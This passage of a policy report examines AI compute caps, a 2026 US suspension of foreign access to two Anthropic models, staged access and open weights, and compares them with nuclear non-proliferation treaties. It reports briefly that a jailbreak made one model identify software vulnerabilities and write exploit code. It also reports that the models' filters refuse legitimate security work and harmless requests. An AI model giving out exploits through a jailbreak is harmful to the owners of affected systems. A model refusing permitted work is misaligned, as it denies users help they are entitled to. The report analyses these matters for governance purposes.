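10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

With 16-bit numbers it would take four years. The shorter time is the right one to plan for, because the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full and a cheater would choose the faster method.

Needing two years to reach the cap makes secret training on one small cluster unattractive. If the draft left clusters of up to 100 chips unmonitored, a hidden 100-chip cluster could reach the cap in 117 days, and a 1,000-chip cluster could do so in 12 days. Safety is therefore a reason for the rule to cover small server rooms, and it is unrelated to holding back poor countries.

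The monitoring threshold also depends on the cap. If negotiators raised the cap tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, they could leave clusters of up to 160 chips unmonitored and keep the same two-year margin. At the 2025 prices the authors quote, the smallest monitored cluster would cost around $5 million rather than $500,000. The higher cap would spare many small institutions from monitoring but allow training runs ten times as large. The authors chose a low cap partly because, as algorithms improve, 10^24 FLOP will produce more capable models than it does today.

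By the same arithmetic, sixteen unmonitored chips could reach the limit on further training of older models in 73 days, so a small laboratory anywhere could break that rule without owning a monitored cluster. The authors suggest that the monitoring threshold might therefore have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which could increase the burden on small institutions after they had accepted it.

### Universities and firms in poorer countries

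H100s usually come in servers of eight. A university that owns two such servers has 16 H100s, the most it can have in one building without being monitored. If it added a third server in the same building, all three would be monitored, even if they belonged to different departments. Three servers would have cost about $750,000 in 2025.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed the draft's limits, because the draft also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, exceed that. The American rule of November 2026 on renting computing power to Chinese companies has a threshold about 47 times as high as the draft's limit on computing speed, so the safety treaty would cover much smaller clusters than the export control.

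The types of institution affected are clear enough, though a complete list would be hard to compile. Scher and colleagues expect that even governments with police powers may struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips. The draft's examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer, even a country's only scientific one. A hospital group or bank that ran AI on more than 16 H100-equivalents of its own would also be covered, even if it never trained a model.

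National AI projects are the most sensitive case. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 21 projects that were training models from scratch below the frontier in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, mentions plans for national models in Qatar, Iraq and Oman, and describes India's Sarvam 105B as a public-private partnership.

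A rule of thumb shows which of these projects would need approval. *Compute-intensive models*, a table by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the FLOP for several models by multiplying six by the number of parameters, or weights, and by the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). By this formula, a modest model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 240 billion tokens. Many language models trained from scratch would exceed that. If Iraq trained its national model this way, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present in an Iraqi data centre and sign a form before the work could start. They would also see the training data, which might include government records. The draft forbids them to carry data away, but that will not reassure every government.

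CNAS found that countries that want a national model usually fine-tune an open-weight model, which is cheaper than training one from scratch. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and fine-tuning it means training it a little further, in this case on local text. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which open-weight model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the level at which inspectors get involved. A ministry could do this on two ordinary servers without notifying anyone.

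The cap would still affect such a ministry, because companies would stop releasing larger open-weight models for it to build on. The ministry could keep the models it had already downloaded, but the country would stop getting free improvements. This loss is easy to miss when looking only at who trains large models.

### Who has trained above the cap

Epoch AI identified 33 models, in a list from mid-2025, that developers had probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, or ten times the cap. Another Epoch AI count covers models above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap, up to about September 2025. Sorting the shorter list by the developer's home country gives the following picture:

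| Developer's home | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 320 |
| China | 4 | 169 |
| European Union | 2, both French | 45 |
| United Kingdom | None counted separately | 42 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | No separate figure |

The American total includes six models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. The number of models above the cap falls between the figures in the two columns, and Scher and colleagues put it at 50 to 100 in mid-2025. China's share looks larger above the cap than above 10^25 FLOP, because DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B nearly 8 × 10^24.

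Some of these estimates are rough. When developers disclose too little, Epoch infers the FLOP from a model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it against known cases. The margin for the shorter list is comfortable, however. The Saudi model, built by the oil company Aramco, would still be slightly above the cap even if Epoch had overestimated its FLOP by a factor of ten.

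The concentration seems to have continued since then. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 shows that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the estimated computing power that went into frontier models. According to Epoch, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 500 times the cap.

No developer in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia appears on the list of 33. Outside China, the only entry from the Global South is from one of the world's richest oil companies. Some smaller countries appear at lower levels of compute. Our World in Data, which also uses Epoch's figures, includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among those with models above 10^23 FLOP. Such models would either need inspectors' approval or exceed the cap. But the companies that had to cancel their plans when a cap of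 10^24 FLOP took effect would be overwhelmingly American and Chinese.

### The draft agreement against the four tests

The cap would apply in every country, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would be illegal in Texas, Shenzhen and São Paulo alike. But the rules for administering it give the United States and China approval power over projects in the monitored band. An American developer would therefore need approval from one foreign government, while a Brazilian developer would need it from two. The United States could block a Brazilian project, but Brazil would have no such power over American projects.

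The cap binds the leaders most tightly. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Measured by the number of chips, monitoring would also fall mostly on American companies, since Epoch AI estimates that five of them held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But monitoring could be harder for small institutions to comply with. A physics department with 24 chips doesn't have the lawyers and compliance staff that Amazon has to file a register every 90 days. Brookings found data centres specialised in AI in only 32 countries, so a university elsewhere that had to move its chips might have no suitable place nearby to put them.

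The draft would preserve part of the existing lead. Companies could keep running models they had already trained above the cap, while a newcomer could never train an equivalent. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would stop those older models from improving much, so the lead would remain but not grow. In the chip industry, the United States and China would both have to consent before anyone sold a member state the machines that make AI chips, after assessing the risk that the buyer might leave the agreement. This rule is sensible, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and withdraw. But countries that already have factories would keep them, while a country that wanted its first would need that consent to buy the machines.

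The draft does worst on who has a say. Only the council can approve lasting changes to the thresholds, the definition of a covered cluster or the limits on research, and everyone outside it must accept them. Brazil could have stayed out of the treaty in the thought experiment, but under this draft it would have little choice about joining, because refusing would mean losing normal access to new chips and perhaps facing sanctions.

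This is the easiest defect to repair. The cap would work just as well technically if other regions had a few rotating seats on the council, or if changes that tightened monitoring of small clusters needed wider consent. The two big powers would lose some speed and probably some enthusiasm, but negotiators could meet diplomats' objections to the draft's governance without raising the cap.

A government that calls the whole agreement an AI apartheid would be wrong about the training limit, which contributes most to safety, but right about much of the rest. The accusation of discrimination is strongest against the chip register, the frozen lead and the two-member council.

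### Latecomers

The usual objection to a uniform cap is that it stops latecomers from doing what earlier developers have already done. American companies trained models with hundreds of times the permitted FLOP, earned money from them and learned from the experience. The cap would make it illegal for an Indian company to do the same in 2028.

One reply is that the leaders would have to stop too, and that latecomers were not about to catch up anyway. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that can afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP today would have to increase the compute per run fivefold every year just to stay 500 times behind the largest known run. For most countries, a halt would freeze a gap that was growing or, at best, constant.

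That reply is right about computing power, but it leaves out better algorithms, which let developers catch up with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 in five to six years without breaking the cap. The leaders would have better models by then, but the latecomer would have its own model of Grok 4's quality. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because such research would undermine the cap. With both computing power and algorithmic research restricted, an ability that would have spread to dozens of countries within a decade might stay with a few American and Chinese companies for much longer.

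Exempting latecomers would defeat the purpose of a compute cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would reach the present frontier within a couple of years. A superintelligence built in Bangalore would be as dangerous as one built in San Francisco. Whether it is unjust to bar latecomers from building one thus depends largely on whether the danger is real. Under a cap, a government that believes in the danger loses the right to build something it should not want anyone, including itself, to build. Governments that doubt the danger will see the cap as a rich country's excuse, however the thresholds are adjusted.

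A government that accepts the danger can still object that a cap lets the leaders keep their old models. The leaders could respond by retiring those models, publishing them or guaranteeing access to them. But retiring them would deprive hundreds of millions of users of a service, and publishing them would be reckless if they were already dangerous. Guaranteeing access would leave the newcomer a customer who depended on the leaders' good faith.

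The size of this problem depends on when the cap begins. If the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP and the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, delaying it by two years would increase the ratio of training compute between the largest existing model and the largest permitted new one from 500 to 12,500. Countries that resent the frozen lead would therefore do better with an early cap than a late one.

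## Limits on access to frontier models

Compute caps exist only in drafts, but governments and companies already limit who may use the most capable models. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models. The order was legally an export control, but it worked as a limit on access to frontier models and gave other governments a real restriction to react to.

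### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that look for and repair flaws in important software. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access to Mythos, in sectors such as energy, water, health and telecommunications.

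On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

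The reason for the order came out piecemeal. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's position was that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from capabilities they could already get elsewhere.

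Access came back in stages, and American organisations were served first:

| Date in 2026 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 | Customers with access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Project Glasswing partners in several countries | The public worldwide |
| From 12 June | None | None |
| From 26 June | More than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies | None |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about other partners | The public worldwide |

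In exchange, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research. The announcement contains no such promises to any other government, though Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its release.

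The legal basis for these limits was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated access to a model as an export, and that its earlier advisory opinions on remote use of software suggested it was not one. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required. One department could therefore quickly cut off access for the rest of the world on its own.

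### What other governments objected to

Some of the first complaints came from rich allies of the United States. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that emergency measures should not be "discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). In the same statement he agreed that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns, and he objected only to sorting users by nationality, which is discrimination in the narrow sense used in trade policy. This is modest evidence that a government can denounce one restriction without committing itself to oppose all of them. But the Commission speaks for wealthy countries that expect to be treated as partners, and a government without that expectation might not draw the distinction so carefully.

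AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* judged the short-term loss to Europe small, since other models were good enough for most work and access would probably return. It made an exception for some cyberdefence, including that of the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which also lost access. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the EU then had to negotiate with the White House rather than with the company that makes the models.

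The leaders of the G7, seven large, rich democracies, met in Évian from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still off. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared the worry and wanted democratic nations to have unrestricted access to protect their critical infrastructure. This would have included India but excluded China and much of the Global South.

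Leaders at the summit discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use American models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Clubic reports that they reached no agreement. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's chief executives went further and proposed a US-led coalition to set AI rules, also without a binding outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Either plan would have changed who was included but still left others out. A French bank would have been included, while a Zambian bank running the same software would have needed Washington to count it, or Zambia, as trusted.

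### China's offer of free models

On the last day of the summit, Beijing announced that it was speeding up the creation of WAICO. Xinhua's *China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives no reason for the timing, but the contrast with Évian was useful to China whether or not anyone had planned it. Chinese commentators drew this contrast openly. Wang and Zhang's *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (2026), published in *China Daily*, likened the American order to Cold War tactics.

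Semafor reported that at a UN conference in Geneva in July, Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere how free, open-weight Chinese models could help their economies. The heads of the American frontier companies stayed away. A week later Xi Jinping urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source".

China gave up little by making this offer, because its companies had already published these models for anyone to download, including Americans. A ministry that takes one still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run it. The offer also did not settle who would get a Chinese model as good at breaking into computers as Mythos. Some of the intended beneficiaries were avoiding reliance on China alone. Tanzania, whose national fibre network Chinese firms built, is developing a national model that local start-ups can combine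 with either Chinese or American AI. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Semafor's reporter found officials worried about undisclosed training data and about answers that follow the Chinese government's position on subjects such as Taiwan.

### Use, security and nationality

A government or company might refuse someone a frontier model on three grounds: what the person wants to do with it, how well they can protect it, and which country they belong to.

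Refusing requests based on their use is the easiest limit to defend on safety grounds. Fable's filters are small AI systems that check each request and block it if the user seems to be asking for, say, a chain of software exploits. They treat a request from Lagos the same as one from Chicago. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to stop anything ambiguous, so they also block much legitimate security work. An engineer who needs that work done must get access to Mythos by proving who she is and what she is defending. A large American bank can do this more easily than a small Kenyan one, so a neutral rule may still favour organisations that the developer already knows.

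An organisation's weak security is also a safety concern. If a hospital's staff share one password, a criminal could use the hospital's account to attack other hospitals. A developer can reasonably ask for separate logins, activity records and someone on call when an account behaves strangely. These requirements are fair if the developer publishes them and admits anyone who meets them, but poorer organisations will fail them more often and should get help paying for the improvements. Lutnick appealed partly to security when he restored Mythos on 26 June, citing "diversion risks" and safeguards, but the organisations he approved were all American. If security had been the real test, some of the foreign organisations that Anthropic had already accepted into Glasswing would presumably have passed.

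The order of 12 June restricted access solely by nationality, which is a very poor way to tell dangerous users from safe ones. As written, it shut out a Canadian engineer who had helped build the model in San Francisco but not an American convicted of computer fraud.

Nationality can matter in a narrower way, because a government may be able to force companies on its territory to hand over a tool. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but finds no precedent for using it to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. A refusal limited to a few intelligence services would have been much easier to defend.

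A nationality limit would still have been a national security measure protecting one country, and Beijing would have had no reason to see it as a safety measure. Chinese officials fear that someone could turn Mythos against China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. A rule that keeps the model from Chinese hackers but leaves it with American agencies does not address that fear. Nationality limits therefore confirm the charge of discrimination even when the danger is real, whereas limits on use could in principle bind American agencies too.

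### The case for staged access

Developers were already restricting their most capable models before Lutnick's letter, and for a better reason. Under staged access, a developer gives a dangerous new ability to defenders first and to the public later, in a weaker form or with filters. Defenders use the model to find flaws in widely used software and report them to the software's makers, who issue fixes. The method relies on users installing these fixes before attackers have a comparable tool to find the same flaws.

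OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has also limited access to its models. In June it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. In September it reserved the strongest cyber functions of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, for a small group.

Staged access can also benefit countries outside the group. A bank in Lusaka that runs the same database as a bank in New York receives the same patch. But nobody in the group is likely to examine a tax portal that a local contractor wrote for one African government. Patches also show attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that install them slowly, as those with few technical staff usually do, can be worse off for a while.

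Critics mostly object to the way governments and companies choose who gets access. Clubic's list of countries that had Mythos includes France, Japan and India, but none in Africa or Latin America. After 26 June, the list of who had access was a government annex that Lutnick could change "at any time". Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral AI, said at the summit that the central question for other countries was who controls their AI supply. Mistral sells an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but the events of that week supported him. A Chinese commentary quoted by Deccan Chronicle calls the American idea of control an order partly defined by American companies. It also complains that Washington has "repeatedly retreated" from guarding the security boundaries around AI, so its author evidently wants boundaries but wants someone else to set them.

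In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". The benefits and harms of staged access both depend on the size of this gap. If it is small, excluded countries lose little, but the limit also offers little protection because attackers can use the alternatives. With a large gap, the limit may prevent serious attacks, but it also divides the world into AI haves and have-nots. A government therefore can't consistently claim that a model is uniquely dangerous and that countries lose little by being denied it. In June, the US government acted as if the gap were large, while Anthropic's tests suggested that there was no gap for the abilities described in Amazon's report.

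### Open weights

A company that sells access to a model can later close an account, add a filter or turn the model off, as Anthropic did within hours. If it publishes the weights, users can download them, copy them and run the model on their own machines, where the company can't turn it off. China's open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total, according to WAM's *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance* (2026). Withdrawing a model from the original website would not delete those copies.

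Publishing Fable's weights would also remove most of its protection. The filters run alongside the model on servers that Anthropic controls, and the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Someone with the weights could run the model without the filters and keep no records. The model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but they could undo this with further training. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so publishing Fable's weights would come close to publishing the dangerous version, Mythos.

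A government that has just watched Washington cut off a service, however, wants a model that nobody can recall. A ministry can run such a model on its own computers, keep its records in the country and adapt the model to a local language. Price also matters. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries as a good compromise between cost and performance, and that in the week of the suspension the four most used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers, all came from Chinese companies. One Chinese company responded to the suspension by saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Open weights attract the ministry because they cannot be recalled, but this also makes them dangerous once a model can do serious harm, so no choice of wording in the rules will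 remove the conflict.

A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would affect countries unequally even if it applied to every developer and named no country. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose little because they already keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies would give up the open models that win them users and earn their government goodwill. Developing countries would lose access to free models and might have to buy from the companies least affected by the ban. They would have reason to ask whether that was the ban's purpose.

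### The dispute over Kimi K3

They could point to the dispute over Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, the day WAICO was founded. Moonshot claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. American officials accused the company of distilling leading American models, which means training its own model on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "Open source is not open season on American IP", and Washington threatened investigations and sanctions.

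*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives Beijing's first direct reply. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation was common in both countries. It also pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models, because losing them would make American companies less competitive.

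The dispute was about copying and competition. Whether K3 could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid is a separate question, since knowing that a model was stolen doesn't show whether it is dangerous. But if distillation transfers a dangerous ability from a closed model to an open one, stopping it serves safety as well as the American company's profits. Even then, outsiders cannot easily tell which of these a government cares about, and a safety rule introduced alongside sanctions on Moonshot would look like part of the same trade dispute.

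### How long the closed models stay ahead

How quickly open models catch up limits what any restriction on closed models can achieve. If open developers reproduce a dangerous ability six months after it appears, defenders have at most six months to make repairs, even if the government meant to give them two years. Only a limit on publishing model weights could lengthen that period, and only if Chinese developers complied with it.

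Open models lag frontier models by different amounts in different abilities, so a single average can mislead. The lag had already fallen to zero for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 also found. It was longer for the most advanced attacks. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. K3 appeared about five weeks after Mythos, but good scores on general benchmarks do not establish that it could find and exploit flaws as well. A rule on open weights should depend on how far open models lag in the specific ability that worries people, which requires testing that ability rather than ranking models.

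### Testing and access for defenders

An international body could carry out such tests before a developer published a model's weights. It would have to test the model as a hostile user would, with no filters and with the refusals trained away. Fable might then pass as a hosted service but fail if its weights were to be made downloadable. Anyone could publish a model that passed, whoever had made it, and the body would leave accusations of copying to the courts. Most of the open models that ministries use now would presumably pass.

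The body could borrow from a scale for judging jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. None of these criteria refers to nationality. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first criterion, adding to existing tools. An outside tester could have checked that account within days. Instead, the government and the company under suspicion settled the matter between themselves.

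Testing by outsiders is feasible. American and British government researchers already do it, and an American executive order of 2 June asks companies to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*. Adding Chinese, Indian or Brazilian testers would be harder. Developers would fear that the testers might learn how to copy the model, and the testing body's computers would attract spies. The testers could instead use the model at the developer's own site, with no way to remove the weights, but developers would then have to admit testers from rival countries, such as Americans at Moonshot or Chinese testers at Anthropic.

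For closed models, the most useful remedy is to give defenders in every region early access. National computer-emergency teams, power companies and big hospitals could apply under published security rules. Those that fell short could receive funding to meet the rules, and those that lost access could appeal. Glasswing already included organisations in more than one country before the order of 12 June, so the idea needs no new technology. If a developer did not trust an organisation with the model, it could run the model on code the organisation submitted and return a list of flaws. Most governments would not send their most sensitive code to a company in San Francisco, but they might send it to a regional centre they helped to run.

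These remedies do less for a country that wants independence and not just protection from hackers. It would still be a customer whose access could be revoked, which weakens any bargain that offers access in return for restraint. Such a country could more readily accept a ban on releasing dangerous open weights if the ban expired for each model once widely available tools could do the same things. Releasing the weights would add little danger by then, and the country would gain access that nobody could revoke, although it would have to wait for it.

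## Earlier treaties accused of discrimination

Developing countries accused treaties of entrenching the advantages of powerful states long before anyone proposed a compute cap. Three of those treaties restricted technologies that poorer countries wanted for peaceful purposes: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer from industrial chemicals. The decisions of China, India and Brazil on whether to join each treaty are the closest thing to a test of whether a government that complains of discrimination will sign anyway.

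### The nuclear bargain

The NPT divides countries into two classes by date. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Four articles contain the bargain between the two classes:

- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them.
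- Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", provided they respect Articles I and II. It also asks those with the technology to share it.
- Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

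Article III adds inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which only the non-nuclear-weapon states must accept. The treaty therefore exempts the nuclear-weapon states from its main restriction and preserves their lead. The compute cap that Scher and colleagues drafted would treat countries much more equally, since it would stop American training runs too.

The inequality kept few countries out. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly voted 95 to 4 to commend the treaty, with 21 abstentions. The four opponents, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia, have all since joined. The treaty now has about 190 members. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most members had no prospect of building a bomb, and they gained a promise that their neighbours would not build one either.

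They also gained help with nuclear energy and some influence over the inspectors. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks for weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and that the members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. India usually holds one of the 13, although it never joined the NPT. Two powers alone would run the draft AI agreement, so its inspectors would answer to a far less representative body than the IAEA's inspectors do.

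However, the aid had conditions. By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union talked about safeguards (inspections and accounting for nuclear material) as much as about technical assistance, and members noticed "that strings were attached", according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's (2024) review of a history of the agency.

### The suppliers' club

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common conditions for exports in 1978. Since 1992 it has normally required buyers without recognised nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection. The group coordinates national export controls and decides by consensus, so a buyer outside the group has no vote.

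Countries that had renounced nuclear weapons complained that a group of supplier countries was taking back part of what they had been promised in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The suppliers replied that the treaty did not oblige them to sell equipment for making bomb fuel to everyone who asked. Both readings fit the text, which provides for the "fullest possible exchange" but does not specify who decides what is possible. In 2021, China revived the complaint in a General Assembly resolution it sponsored on peaceful uses.

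An AI treaty would invite the same dispute if the United States still required licences for chip sales to countries that had signed. Brazil, for example, might accept a cap on training and still need American permission to buy chips for a hospital network.

The memory of nuclear aid already affects how some people see American offers of AI. The Express Tribune's *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), a Pakistani commentary, takes its title from President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology under supervision. It describes nuclear expertise as leased, "with the lessor retaining the right of eviction", and expects AI to be offered on the same terms. Pakistan refused to join the NPT and built nuclear weapons, so American sanctions against it were hardly arbitrary. But the comparison with a lease is accurate, and Washington's suspension of two Anthropic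 models in June further supports it.

### China's accession

China attacked the NPT from the start as a plan by Washington and Moscow to keep their nuclear monopoly. The treaty recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested its first bomb in 1964, but China stayed out for 24 years. It joined the IAEA in 1984, when it wanted foreign reactors for its growing economy, and by then its leaders were saying they opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. France announced in June 1991 that it would join the NPT, and China made the same announcement two months later. Had it stayed out, it would have been the only recognised nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, while it was trying to end the isolation that followed the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. China acceded in March 1992.

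China accepted the same treaty text that its officials had denounced for two decades, and the reversal did it no obvious harm. This is strong evidence against the idea that public accusations prevent Beijing from changing its position later. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a restriction on itself, because China joined in the privileged class and kept its weapons. The draft AI agreement would also give China a privileged position, with a veto on the council, but it would make Chinese companies stop large training runs, which is a real sacrifice.

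China's behaviour changed slowly. It had helped Pakistan's weapons programme before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and in the mid-1990s American officials discovered that a Chinese company had sold magnets for uranium centrifuges to Pakistan. In 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors, and in 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It has done much less about disarmament. Outside estimates put its arsenal at fewer than 300 warheads when it joined the treaty and about 600 in 2025.

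### India's refusal

In 1965, India was among the non-aligned countries that persuaded the General Assembly to call for a non-proliferation treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India judged that the final text lacked this balance and refused to sign. Its politicians came to call the system "nuclear apartheid", and Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, used the phrase in the title of a *Foreign Affairs* essay after India's nuclear tests of May 1998.

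India also had a military reason to refuse. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and two years later China had nuclear weapons. A treaty that let China keep its weapons while India gave up the option of building them was unfair, and Indian strategists also considered it dangerous, so it is hard to know how much the unfairness mattered by itself. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh said in 2009 that India was willing to join as a nuclear-weapon state, which would have kept the treaty's two classes and moved India into the one allowed nuclear weapons.

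India's behaviour under more equal treaties suggests that its complaint of discrimination was more than an excuse. It ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1974, the year of its first nuclear test. It was also an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to the great powers as to everyone else. In 1997 India declared a secret stock of chemical weapons, and by 2009 it had destroyed all of it under inspection. Although these weapons were worth much less to India than nuclear ones, it did give them up under equal terms.

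India never signed the NPT, but in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted it from the group's main export condition. India opened its civilian reactors to inspection and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its weapons and its military facilities. It therefore gained most of the access to nuclear trade that other countries had given up the bomb partly to get. China has since blocked India from joining the group, on the grounds that India has not signed the NPT. A large country that expects an exemption like India's has less reason to sign an AI agreement early, whatever it thinks of the terms.

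### Brazil's late accession

Brazil abstained in the 1968 vote, and its diplomats described the NPT as part of an attempt to freeze the distribution of world power. In 1975 it arranged to buy reactors from West Germany, along with technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Its armed forces also ran a secret nuclear programme. The country returned to civilian government in 1985, and its 1988 constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activities. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency through which each inspects the other. Brazil joined the NPT only in 1998, after it had already followed the treaty's main rule for years.

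Brazil's Congress approved joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the understanding that the nuclear-weapon states would take effective steps to disarm, as Article VI requires. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, so in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Brazil declined to sign it. In 2004, citing commercial secrets, Brazil screened its centrifuges from inspectors at its enrichment plant in Resende until the two sides compromised. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament, and by 2025 Brazil still had no Additional Protocol.

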